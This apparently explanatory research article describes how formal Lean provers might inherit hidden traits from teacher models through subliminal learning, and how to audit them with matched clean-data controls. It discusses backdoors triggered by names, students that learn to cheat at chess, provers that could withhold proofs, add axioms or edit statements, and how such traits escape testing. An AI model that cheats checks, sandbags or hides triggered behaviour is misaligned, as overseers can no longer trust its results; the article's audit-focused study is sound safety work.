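# Auditing a formal theorem prover for traits inherited from its teacher model

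## What a formal-only prover is and how it is trained from a general model

A formal theorem prover is a program that writes mathematical proofs in a language precise enough for another program to check them. Most recent provers are language models, and they usually write in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A small prover, the student, often trains on proofs written by a larger general-purpose model, the teacher. Experiments on chat models since 2025 have found that a student can acquire a teacher's preferences and misbehaviour from data in which a reader would find no trace of either. Someone who suspects this of a chat model can start by asking it questions. A formal-only prover outputs only formal text and can't answer them, so an auditor has to work from its proofs, its failures and its internals.

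### A theorem in Lean

Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem sum_swap (a b c : Nat) : (a + b) + c = c + (b + a) := by
  rw [Nat.add_comm a b]
  exact Nat.add_comm (b + a) c
```

The first line names the theorem and, after the second colon, states that (a + b) + c equals c + (b + a) for any natural numbers a, b and c. The word `by` opens a proof written in tactics, which are commands that transform what remains to be proved. The proof state is what remains to be proved at a given moment, together with the facts available. At the start it holds three hypotheses (a, b and c are natural numbers) and one goal, the equation. The tactic `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces a + b with b + a, so the goal becomes (b + a) + c = c + (b + a). `Nat.add_comm`, a lemma from Lean's library, justifies this replacement because it states that the order of addition does not matter. A lemma is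 an already proved statement that a new proof may cite. The last line cites the same lemma for the numbers b + a and c, which leaves no goals.

The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, makes the final check. Lean represents a theorem as a type and a proof as a term of that type (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026, *AIPROVER*). A type is roughly a specification that a piece of data can meet, as 7 meets the specification "natural number". Lean translates the two tactic lines into a term, and the kernel checks that the term has the type given in the first line. A tactic may be buggy or very elaborate, but the kernel rejects any bad term it produces. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) scores a proof 1 if it passes and 0 if it does not, and also gives a separate verdict on each tactic.

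The same theorem can have many proofs. The kernel would also have accepted the single line `omega`, which calls a procedure for linear arithmetic, as a proof of the theorem above. For harder theorems the choice is enormous, because a prover can draw on lemmas from Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) puts Mathlib at more than 255,000 proofs. The kernel accepts any valid proof, whichever lemmas it uses, so a prover's choice of lemmas could show a preference.

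Provers also differ in how often they call Lean. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) distinguishes step-level provers, which write one tactic for one proof state and wait for the result, from whole-proof provers, which write the entire script and submit it once. An agentic prover falls between the two and chooses when to call Lean, search the library or run other tools.

### How a teacher's proofs become training data

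Developers collect theorem statements in Lean, the teacher generates candidate proofs, and Lean filters out the ones that fail. The student then learns to predict the text of the remaining proofs token by token. This step is supervised fine-tuning, and the pretrained model it starts from is the base model. Training a student on a teacher's output is called distillation. Many pipelines then add reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts theorems itself and the reward depends on whether Lean accepts its proofs.

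Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the filter most clearly in *Pythagoras-Prover*. They used one model to translate mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean statements, then translated each statement back to catch errors of meaning. A second model, the specialised prover Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, made two independent attempts to prove each statement that survived. If Lean verified at least one proof, the statement and its proof went into the training set. This produced about 800,000 verified examples. The filter would work the same way if a general model wrote the proofs.

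*daVinci-Prover* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is a good example of training provers from a general teacher. The teacher is DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, which has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active at a time. The students start from two Qwen base models, Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. The teacher repeatedly edited, checked and revised a Lean file, for at most 30 turns per problem, on problems drawn mainly from a pool of about 99,000. Zhu and colleagues kept only the successful runs, then removed those that were repetitive, very short or too long for the student's context. This left about 36,000 runs for fine-tuning.

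Before that step, the students went through a much larger one, "mid-training" on 33.7 billion tokens of proof-related text, most of it built with the same teacher or a sibling version. The text included plans for splitting a theorem into lemmas, comparisons of candidate tactics, and diagnoses of failed proofs. The smaller student came close to its teacher on easier problems. On MiniF2F, a set of 244 high-school olympiad problems, it proved 93.9% within eight attempts, compared with the teacher's 95.9%. The gap was wider on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from a hard undergraduate competition, where the student proved 24.9% and the teacher 39.7%.

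In this pipeline, the Lean kernel filters only part of what passes from teacher to student. Lean certified the proof at the end of each of the 36,000 runs, but the student also trained on the turns that led there, including failed attempts. The mid-training text contains natural-language plans and Lean errors, which were never meant to pass the kernel. In a later stage, Leang and colleagues also trained on proofs they had not run through Lean. When they checked a random 2,000 of these, 87.8% passed.

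Even a perfect filter would test only validity, so the teacher's choice among valid proofs enters the training data unchanged. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar effect in a visible habit, the number of intermediate steps in a proof. On the hardest problems, mid-training raised this number in the smaller student's first checked proof from 5.13 to 9.57, while the teacher averaged 10.17. This habit is not a hidden trait, since the training data openly demonstrates how to break proofs into steps, but the result does show that a student learns a manner of proving along with the ability to prove.

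More than one laboratory has used general models as teachers. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash to produce 281,000 examples of splitting a goal into lemmas and 151,000 of proving the lemmas, then fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-8B on both. During reinforcement learning, whenever the student failed to prove a lemma too many times, a general model tried it, and its successful proofs could be added to the training data. A teacher's influence can therefore continue after the first round of fine-tuning, so an auditor who wants to know where a prover's data came from has to ask about every stage of training.

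### Why anyone wants a prover that cannot talk

A formal prover is attractive because people can trust a checked proof without trusting its author. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases a programme for AI safety on this. Checking a proof takes little compute, even when finding it is extremely hard. For example, a verifier for the proof language MetaMath takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. A powerful AI system of unknown intentions could therefore search for proofs, and people could rely on the results without relying on the system. A formal-only prover also gives no explanations or advice, so it cannot mislead anyone with prose.

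In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) ran an off-the-shelf general model, Anthropic's Fable-5, with no extra training, and it proved 669 of the 672 PutnamBench problems. A proof was accepted only if it proved a theorem statement that the model could not edit, used only permitted axioms (statements that Lean takes as true without proof) and passed the kernel's check, regardless of whether the model reported success.

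Each of those conditions closes a loophole. A prover that can add an axiom can assume what it should prove, and one that can edit the statement can prove something easier. The software around the kernel can also fail. Kripner and Straka found that the interface they used to communicate with Lean had accepted some invalid proofs, and they now export every proof and recheck it as standalone code.

The guarantee covers only the truth of the formal statement, which may not express what its human author meant. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write verified programs in Dafny, a language with a similar kind of checker. The models' verified score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but inspection showed that part of the gain came from exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. The guarantee also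 doesn't cover missing proofs. Ganguly and colleagues accept a proof of either a statement or its negation, and they write that the task "gives no signal" when the prover delivers neither. An outsider then cannot tell whether the theorem was too hard. This uncertainty is the main reason to audit a prover even though a checker verifies every proof it finishes.

### How a prover comes to write only formal text

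The strongest provers today are not formal-only. Seed-Prover 1.5 reasons in natural language before turning to Lean, and the daVinci-Prover students learned from data full of plans and commentary. A prover can lose its natural-language output in several ways, and an auditor's options depend heavily on which one applies.

**Restricting the output.** The simplest way to make a formal-only prover is to leave a general model unchanged and restrict its output. A filter can discard everything except the Lean code, or a grammar can block any next token that would make the output impossible for Lean to parse. *VERITAS* (2026) takes a similar approach, prompting a general model to return only a list of tactic strings. A prompt is weaker than a filter because the model may ignore it, but in both cases the underlying model can still hold an ordinary conversation. An auditor with access to that model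 can remove the filter and question it directly. Every method for auditing chat models then applies, with the same weaknesses, such as the risk that the model may answer falsely. An auditor who sees only the filtered interface cannot use these methods, so access to the model is the first thing to negotiate.

A base model that could converse may lose the ability after enough training on formal text. There seems to be no good measurement of this loss in provers. The closest work is daVinci-Prover, whose mid-training stage included no general text. Zhu and colleagues list this as a limitation because they think such text is necessary to preserve general capabilities. But they evaluated only theorem proving, so we don't know how much conversational ability the students lost. Leang and colleagues dropped the worked explanation and trained on the bare proof when the two together exceeded 8,192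 tokens. A developer who did this for every example would teach the student to write proofs without comment.

Such a prover has no filter that the auditor could remove to recover ordinary language. The auditor could try to restore language with a little conversational fine-tuning, but this would change the model being audited, and its fluent answers might then reflect the new data more than the original prover. The base model is more useful because it can still use ordinary language, and its weights are often public, which lets the auditor compare the two models weight by weight.

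**Training from scratch.** A model trained only on formal text has no earlier conversational ability to recover. NanoProof is the closest example, although its training begins with general mathematical text before moving on to human-written Lean proofs and then to proofs it finds itself. Kripner and Straka trained it from random weights to read a proof state and write either a tactic or an estimate of how much proof remains. It is much weaker than the fine-tuned provers, solving 50.8% of MiniF2F within sixteen attempts. An auditor can examine the proofs, activations and weights of such a prover, but has no earlier conversational model to compare them with.

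The middle case most needs new methods, because the prover could have inherited traits from its general teacher and auditors cannot simply ask it about them.

### Traits, weight updates and subliminal learning

An ability is something a model can do, such as proving a quarter of PutnamBench. A trait, or disposition, is a stable tendency in what a model does when it could do otherwise, such as naming the owl as its favourite animal or cheating on a test when cheating is rewarded. Leaving certain theorems unproved while being able to prove them would be a trait. From the outside, this trait is hard to tell apart from a lack of ability, because the proof is missing either way.

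Fine-tuning can affect a student only by changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The weight update is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of a weight matrix W. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the new matrix is W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA of rank 16, with B of size 4,096 by 16 and A of size 16 by 4,096, trains about 131,000. Leang and colleagues used LoRA for supervised fine-tuning but found it unstable in reinforcement learning, where they switched to training all the weights. A real prover's total update may therefore combine both kinds.

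Subliminal learning is a student's acquisition of a teacher's trait from data with no meaningful connection to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered it in *Subliminal Learning*. A teacher that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Nature, 2026), reports that this happens even when references to the trait are removed. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A system prompt tells the teacher to love an animal, and the teacher continues number sequences. A student trains on 10,000 of these continuations, usually with LoRA, and the experimenters then ask it for its favourite animal. The effect is most reliable when the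 student is built from the same model as the teacher. Hu and colleagues also measured how the prompt affects the numbers. Averaged over four animals, the untrained model's prediction error on the sequences was 0.523 with no system prompt and 0.410 with the prompt that had produced them. The effect does not appear in every model, and Nature Asia's summary of the Nature paper notes that the mechanism is unclear and that the traits studied were simple.

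A prover's training data contains Lean proofs instead of number sequences. Hu and colleagues filtered their numbers for correct format, and the trace of the prompt survived. The Lean kernel is a far stricter filter, and a proof allows fewer choices than a list of arbitrary numbers. But a teacher still chooses among lemmas, tactics and the order of steps, and all of these choices reach the student as long as the proof is valid. The idea that a trait could be passed on this way is an inference from the experiments with numbers, none of which involved Lean.

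## Which traits could be inherited and how they could show in proofs

Before testing, an auditor has to decide which traits to look for. That requires knowing what a prover can vary without failing the kernel's check, and which kinds of trait have passed from teachers to students in experiments.

### What the kernel leaves open

Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, pointed out that a proof checker guarantees correctness and leaves every other degree of freedom to whoever writes the proof. The theorem `sum_swap` from the previous section has a one-word proof, `omega`. Lean also accepts this one:

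```
theorem sum_swap (a b c : Nat) : (a + b) + c = c + (b + a) := by
  -- swap the inner sum first
  have owl : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
  have spare : c = c := rfl
  rw [owl]
  exact Nat.add_comm (b + a) c
```

The line that starts with two dashes is a comment, and Lean discards it before the kernel does any work. The keyword `have` introduces and names an intermediate fact. The name `owl` could be almost any other word. The fact `spare` is an idle step, meaning that it is true but the rest of the proof never uses it. A prover therefore controls its comments, names, idle steps, proof length and choice of lemmas, as well as whether a proof appears at all.

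A developer can remove some of these freedoms with a short script that deletes comments, replaces every local name with `h1`, `h2` and so on, and drops facts that nothing uses. The choice of lemmas is harder to standardise, because using different lemmas means proving the theorem again. No script can recover a proof that the prover never wrote. Whether the prover writes a proof at all matters most to users, who can rely on any valid proof, however oddly it is written.

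How much of a trait could seep into valid proofs depends on how far the trait shifts the teacher's choices. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure this shift with a "preference gap". For a prompt p and a response r, it is

G(p, r) = log P(r | biased system prompt, p) − average of log P(r | neutral system prompt, p),

where the average runs over several neutral system prompts. They prove that the expected gap over the biased teacher's own responses equals an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is positive as soon as the biased prompt changes the distribution of responses at all.

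Suppose a teacher can finish a proof with either of two lemmas. Without the trait it picks each half the time, and with the trait it picks the first 60% of the time. The expected gap in log probability is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. No reader would notice that in one proof, but a student may train on tens of thousands. If a theorem had only one possible proof, the gap would be zero and the proof would carry no information about the trait. The identity describes everything the teacher writes, but keeping only the proofs that pass Lean changes the distribution, so the identity is only a guide for provers.

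### Traits that have passed through unrelated data

Most early experiments used traits that a one-line system prompt can also produce, such as a favourite animal or a malicious persona. The traits that would worry a prover's users are more complicated and might appear only on certain theorems, or only when the checking software has an exploitable flaw. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Owls* whether more complicated traits can also be inherited.

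One trait was the skill of counting how often a letter occurs in a string of 11 to 13 words. The base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, got 27.3% of these right. Fine-tuning it on 39,600 examples produced a teacher that got 95.2% right. The teacher then answered ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public instruction set for chat assistants, and the experimenters removed any example with words about counting or spelling. A student trained on the remaining 11,000 answers reached 59.8%, while a control student trained on the base model's answers did not improve. The experimenters trained both teacher and student with LoRA on only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. With LoRA on all the linear layers, the student reached 44.1%. The best system prompt the experimenters found gave 29.8%, so the student had learned something that instructions could not supply.

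A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. They then had this teacher continue sequences of numbers and kept the roughly 90,000 continuations most characteristic of it, which contained no names and no French. Three students trained on these numbers answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, with individual students ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%. They answered in French on 0.0% of prompts with male names or no names. For female names that were not in the teacher's training data, the rate was 20.2%.

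The last trait was a readiness to cheat. In the test environment ctfish, a model plays against a chess engine and can win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board state. The experimenters made Qwen3.6-27B cheat by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to its internal activations, and this teacher won 90.6% of its games. It then generated 100,000 number sequences. The three students trained on them tried to hack in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the unmodified model and at most 7.3% for students of harmless teachers. Each student played only 64 episodes, but all three hacked in at least half of them.

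The backdoor and chess figures come from a stronger kind of distillation than that used in the prover pipelines described earlier. At each position, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 likely next tokens, whereas a student trained on filtered Lean proofs learns only from the tokens the teacher wrote. When Dubiński and colleagues tried the backdoor with written tokens alone and a steered teacher, they used 4.5 million sequences, and French first appeared after about 3.4 million. The rate peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. The prover datasets in the previous section held between 36,000 and 800,000 examples, but the counts aren't directly comparable because a proof is much longer than a row of ten numbers.

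A further experiment suggests that skills the base model lacks entirely are the least likely to pass through text. The base model could not predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities explained 38% of the variance in those outputs, compared with the teacher's 92%. A student trained on the teacher's written tokens explained none of it, although it did learn to answer in the right format. Letter counting, which the base model could already do to some extent, did pass through plain text. A prover is therefore more likely to inherit a stronger version of something the base model already does.

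### Code and mathematics as carriers

Number sequences look nothing like proofs, but the effect also occurs with other data, including code. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model that preferred cats write code. They removed every sample containing the word "cat" and used another model to find subtler references, but the students still came to prefer cats. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports transfer of animal preferences on seven new tasks.

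Liu and colleagues compared five carriers, using an owl-loving teacher and a student built from the same Qwen model. Before training, the student chose owls 1.1% of the time. After training on strictly filtered solutions to mathematics problems, it chose them 18.7% of the time. This was the largest effect of the five, although the standard deviation over three runs was 10 points. Made-up symbols in two data formats gave 9.4% and 3.9%. Synthetic Python expressions and real code gave 0.7% and 0.4%, both below the starting rate. The code results conflict with those of Blank and colleagues, but the two groups used different animals and filters, so the reason is unclear.

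The size of the preference gap did not predict which carriers transferred the trait. Per token, the Python expressions had the largest gap of the five carriers (0.144) and transferred nothing, while the mathematics solutions had the smallest (0.002). A tiny gap on a prover's training proofs would therefore give an auditor little assurance that the prover had not inherited a trait.

Lean proofs are mathematics written as code, so these results do not settle whether they would transmit traits. No published experiment appears to have tested subliminal transfer into a Lean prover. The closest evidence comes from the mathematics solutions, but those were written informally, with much more freedom of wording than a formal proof allows.

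### The shared base model

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that gives some reason to expect traits to transfer through any kind of teacher output. As Egan and colleagues restate it, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The theorem assumes that teacher and student share a base model, and this condition has mattered a great deal in practice.

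Dubiński and colleagues trained a student with a different base model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, on the letter-counting teacher's answers. Its accuracy was 9.8% before training and 9.5% after. Direct training on counting raised accuracy to 80.9%, so the model could learn the task. Liu and colleagues tested every pairing of three model families and used each student to select the examples that should affect it most. Every cross-family pairing still showed less of the trait than the same-family case. For instance, a Gemma student chose owls 29.3% of the time after training on a Gemma teacher's numbers and 2.1% after training on a Qwen teacher's.

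Being in the same model family as the teacher is also not enough for a student to inherit a trait. Blank and colleagues used a Qwen2.5-7B teacher that preferred cats to train students of five sizes. The 7B student's preference for cats rose from 2.0% to 67.7%. In the students with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters, it changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) propose that a teacher's love of owls changes the numbers it generates through accidental connections in its weights, unrelated to the meaning of "owl". A student can pick up the trait from those numbers only if it has the same accidental connections. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If meaningful associations carried the trait, the noise should have weakened the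 transfer. Instead, the transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. If they are right, two similar traits need not leave similar marks in the data, and an auditor cannot compile one list of suspicious proof patterns that works for every teacher.

This makes hidden inheritance less likely in the pipelines described earlier, since both daVinci-Prover and Goedel-Code-Prover started from Qwen models and learned from teachers of other families. Blank and colleagues' result suggests it is also less likely when a large general model is distilled into a smaller one of the same family, which is probably the most natural way to make a cheap prover. The risk arises when a developer has a chat model write the proofs and then trains a prover from that same model or its base. A prover that learns from its own accepted proofs over repeated rounds also shares a base with its teacher, but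 a trait could only persist or grow there, since no outside teacher introduces a new one.

A different base model lowers the risk of inheriting traits but doesn't remove it. Hu and colleagues cite work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits crossed between models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects. A set of Lean theorems covers a narrower range. Liu and colleagues cite a paper by Dang, Xie and Younis in which unsafe behaviour crossed between model families through filtered records of agents at work. That result is more relevant to the daVinci-Prover students, because they trained on records of an agent editing and checking Lean files.

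### The context in which a trait appears

A student can inherit a trait but not show it when the test context differs from the training context. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers generated by an owl-loving teacher, always using Qwen's default system prompt, which tells the model its name. When asked for its favourite animal under the same prompt, the student named owls in 21.4% of answers. The rate was 1.0% with an empty system prompt and 1.6% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. It had been 1.3% before training, so changing one sentence of context was enough to hide the trait.

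For cats and eagles, they traced the effect to particular words. When they switched the LoRA update on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the preference came back. Switching it on everywhere except at that word left almost none of the preference. When they trained with an empty system prompt, the effect depended on the formatting markers around each chat turn, and without any chat formatting it disappeared. The text shared between training and testing does not have to name a model. Using a paragraph of nonsense in both raised the preference for eagles from 4.7% to 46.2%.

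A prover's inputs repeat the same instruction, import lines and keyword before each theorem. If inherited traits in provers also depend on such repeated text, an auditor should test with exactly the header used in training, including the same version of the instruction. Fine-tuning the prover further to restore conversation would then look even less attractive, because switching to a chat format is the kind of change that made the owl preference disappear.

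Dependence on context has limits. Dubiński and colleagues' student models learned from number sequences and then cheated at chess, a task that has little in common with number sequences on the surface. They cheated in long, multi-turn episodes with reasoning switched on.

### Is the effect an artifact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues varied the rank of LoRA, which sets how many numbers the update can use, and found that transfer rises and then falls as rank increases. The share of answers naming cats peaked at 39.0% at rank 8. It fell to 10.6% at rank 64 and 1.2% at rank 256, below the untrained model's 9.5%. Under full fine-tuning, the transfer disappeared. Blank and colleagues independently found that full fine-tuning never raised the animal preference above its starting level in three models.

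That is good evidence about the usual animal experiments, and the backdoor results support the same conclusion. When Dubiński and colleagues used rank-8 LoRA on all the attention and feedforward layers, the rate of French answers never exceeded 1.0%. But calling subliminal learning an "artifact" overstates the evidence. Blank and colleagues also fully fine-tuned students on numbers from teachers with steering vectors for styles such as talking like a pirate. The students still acquired the traits, at lower rates than under LoRA. Subliminal learning also works under full fine-tuning in a much smaller system, a handwritten-digit classifier. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public.

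How much an auditor should worry therefore depends on how the prover was trained. On current evidence, the most worrying combination is moderate-rank LoRA on proofs from the prover's own base model, and the least worrying is full fine-tuning on proofs from another model family. Leang and colleagues' recipe, LoRA followed by full training, falls in between, and it is unclear whether the full training would remove a trait acquired during LoRA.

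### From traits to signs in a prover

The table lists traits an auditor could plausibly look for. The second column gives the nearest result in chat models, the third gives a prediction about provers, and the fourth gives an innocent cause that would produce the same effect.

| Trait of the teacher | Nearest result in chat models | Predicted sign in a prover | Innocent cause of the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
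| Readiness to cheat | Hacking at chess: 58.3% against 10.9% | Attempts to add an axiom, edit the statement or exploit a fault in the software around the kernel | Reinforcement learning that happened to reward a loophole |
| Reluctance on one class of theorems | French after a female name: 23.5% against 0.0% | More failures on that class than on equally hard theorems elsewhere | Few training examples of that class |
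| Attachment to a topic | Favourite animals | Lemmas, names or comments from that topic where others would do | A visible habit copied from the teacher's proofs |
| Eagerness to agree with the user | Sycophantic answers | On false statements, more attempts at a proof than at a disproof | Training data made up mostly of true statements |
| Malicious persona | Malicious answers: 29.5% against 0.0% | No clear sign | None needed |

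Cheating should be the easiest of these traits to detect, because even a failed attempt leaves text behind. Most of the evidence would be in rejected proofs, so the auditor needs the prover's complete output, not just the proofs that passed. A prover that is prone to cheating may also behave perfectly when it has no flaw to exploit. Dubiński and colleagues worry about "reward seekers", models that act well in most settings and cheat only in tests with exploitable flaws. An auditor looking for one would have to leave some flaws in place on purpose.

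Reluctance is much harder to catch. In the French experiment, students answered in French only when the prompt contained a female name, so a tester who used only male names would have found nothing. A prover's trigger could be any feature of a theorem, and the theorems in Mathlib have thousands of features. The practical answer is to list in advance the classes of theorems where withholding a proof would benefit someone, such as those certifying that security software is correct, and to test those classes most heavily.

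Partial inheritance complicates this further. In all of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the student showed the trait less strongly than its teacher. Suppose a prover can prove every theorem in a certain class but holds back at random on 23.5% of its attempts. The chance that it holds back on eight attempts in a row is 0.235⁸, or about one in 100,000, so a benchmark that allows eight attempts per theorem would almost certainly miss the trait. If the prover instead holds back on the same 23.5% of theorems every time, the gap remains visible however many attempts are allowed. The French figure is a share of prompts, each answered once, so it does not show which pattern to expect.

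An attachment to a topic might have almost no way to show in a proof. A chat model that loves owls reveals it when someone asks about animals, but a prover's theorems are not about animals. The trait could surface in the names of intermediate facts, as in the example at the start of this section, until a developer's script renames them. A preference for a branch of mathematics would have more chances to show, because many theorems have both an algebraic and an analytic proof. Blank and colleagues' work suggests a way to narrow the list of candidate traits. Across 16 animals, the preferences that transferred were mostly those that a steering vector could induce in the untrained model (a rank correlation of 0.75). An auditor could run the same check on a prover's base model, which still answers questions, and start with the traits that respond. The check would miss some things, since the best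 steering vector for letter counting reached 48.8%, compared with the student's 59.8%.

The malicious persona is the most troubling trait in the table. Liu and colleagues gave a teacher a malicious system prompt and trained a Qwen student on numbers the teacher generated. The student's rate of malicious answers rose from zero to 29.5%, though a Llama student in the same experiment stayed below 1%. A prover doesn't give advice or hold conversations, so it might inherit the same disposition without any effect on its proofs. The disposition would matter if someone later fine-tuned the prover for another job or used its proofs to train the next model.

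## Training a clean-data control to compare with

Almost every sign in the table above has a possible cause other than the teacher, so finding one in a prover is weak evidence of inheritance. Suppose a suspect prover fills its proofs with `have` steps. In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) counted between 0.21 and 0.64 such steps per theorem in three human-written Lean libraries, and between 0.81 and 3.22 in four AI-generated ones. The suspect would look unusual compared with Mathlib, but so would most provers. AI authorship may not even be the reason for the higher counts, because Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs, which people write and review, has 0.89 per theorem.

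Training changes a model in many ways unrelated to the teacher's trait, so comparing the prover with its base model doesn't isolate the trait. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, measured how large these other changes can be. A student model wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, a judge model with a favourite animal scored them, and reinforcement learning trained the student towards higher scores. They trained students in pairs that started from the same weights, used the same prompts and differed only in the judge's animal. The change shared by both students had a standard deviation 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the trait signal. Comparing one student before and after training would have measured mostly this shared change.

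A clean-data control is a second student model trained in the same way as the one being audited, except that its proofs come from a source believed to be free of the trait. Any difference between the two models must then come from the source of the proofs or from chance. No published audit of a Lean prover appears to include such a control, so the evidence for this design comes from other kinds of model.

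### Building the twin

The letter-counting experiment of Dubiński and colleagues is a good example to follow. Their control kept the suspect student's prompts, hyperparameters and seed, but the untuned base model wrote the answers instead of the letter-counting teacher. With LoRA on all linear layers, the control counted correctly 26.6% of the time, about the same as the untuned model, while the suspect student reached 44.1%. Training on everyday answers therefore did not improve counting by itself, and the 17.5-point gap came from which model wrote the answers.

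The audited prover and its control must start from the same base model and separate before the prover is trained on any of the suspect teacher's output. In the daVinci-Prover pipeline, the teacher's influence begins with the mid-training text, so a control that replaced only the later proof runs would still contain that influence. The two models would then look more alike than they should. In Goedel-Code-Prover, the influence could also enter late, because a general model could supply proofs during reinforcement learning.

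The **theorem statements** and the instruction and import lines around them must also match. Nief and colleagues trained and tested students with a system prompt that introduced the model as Qwen, then did the same with one that introduced it as Claude. At LoRA rank 8, students named the wolf in 20.8% of answers with the Qwen prompt and 65.6% with the Claude prompt. If the twins had different headers, an auditor could mistake the header's effect for the teacher's. The two teachers also need identical instructions. Jana and colleagues told their Lean teacher to prefer canonical Mathlib names, and a control teacher without that line would probably name and cite things differently.

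As for the **number of proofs**, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, explain why it matters. They gave a teacher its trait as a known steering vector, trained a student vector on the teacher's number sequences, and measured how close the student's vector came. Along any one direction, the expected squared error after k updates is roughly

(1 − ηλ)^(2k) · δ² + (λ/N) · p², where p = (1 − (1 − ηλ)^k) / λ.

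Here δ is the teacher's component in that direction, η is the learning rate, N is the number of training tokens, and λ measures how strongly the direction affects the numbers the model writes. The term with δ shrinks as the student approaches the teacher. The term with N is noise, which grows as training continues and arises because each token is a single sample from the teacher's probabilities. With 500 sequences the error was lowest after 100 updates, and with 8,000 sequences after 880. Two students with different amounts of data could therefore show different amounts of the same trait after equally long training. Because the formula depends on the number of tokens, an auditor should match the total length of the proofs as well as their number.

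The **hyperparameters** include LoRA's rank and layers, which can make a trait appear or vanish, and the stopping rule. The backdoor student that learned from written tokens lost half of its peak French rate by the end of training, so choosing each twin's best checkpoint separately could create or hide a difference between them.

**Seeds** fix the random choices in training, such as the order of examples, and twins should share them. But Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the teacher's data mattered much more than the training seed. Each new pair of twins therefore needs newly sampled proofs from both teachers. Five students trained on one corpus would all be affected by the same chance features of its proofs.

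### Who writes the clean proofs

No model available to write the clean data differs from the suspect teacher only in the trait. The closest is usually the teacher's own base model or an earlier version of the teacher. If the trait came from a system prompt, the auditor can remove the prompt. If it came from fine-tuning, the same fine-tuning may also have changed how well the teacher proves theorems. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) dealt with this by training a "placebo teacher", a copy of the base model fine-tuned on synthetic documents that never mention animals. For their chess cheater, Dubiński and colleagues similarly added random steering vectors of the same strength to the control teachers. Both methods disturb the clean teacher about as much as the suspect one, but they don't help if the base model already had the trait, because both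 twins could then inherit it and the difference would disappear.

An unrelated model is easier to find, but its skill, style and favourite tactics all differ from the suspect teacher's, and a control trained on its proofs could pick up its traits. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students on number sequences and counted those whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. Between two unrelated families, Pythia and OLMo, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. This cross-family effect is weak but real, since 774 runs beat every control and chance would rarely produce more than 229. The strongest cross-model results in Pythia came after training long enough to damage the student's language modelling, so the effect may be smaller in practical pipelines.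 Training separate controls on proofs from two unrelated models would help, because a difference that appears against both controls is harder to attribute to either model.

Human library proofs are probably the worst match for synthetic training data, though they seem the safest choice for a control. Asher and Pellegrino found median proof lengths of 10 to 17 tokens in the human-written libraries they studied and 22 to 49 in the AI-generated ones. Within computer science alone, the medians were 12 and 34. The theorems differ too, because people have rarely proved the statements in a synthetic training set. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) suggests that human research code is a fairer reference than Mathlib, whose contributors follow a house style. OpenAI's proofs were longer than Mathlib's, stated more intermediate claims and left more hypotheses unused. Compared with research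 code, only the extra claims stood out, although that comparison included just 11 human projects.

Human proofs may not be free of model influence either. Asher and Pellegrino call a library human-written if people review every contribution, even when AI tools drafted some of it. To avoid AI-drafted proofs, an auditor could use an older copy of the library, but proofs break when Lean changes. One human-written project, a formalisation of Carleson's theorem, lost 222 of its 4,898 theorems this way. Longer proofs break more often, which biases the surviving sample towards short ones.

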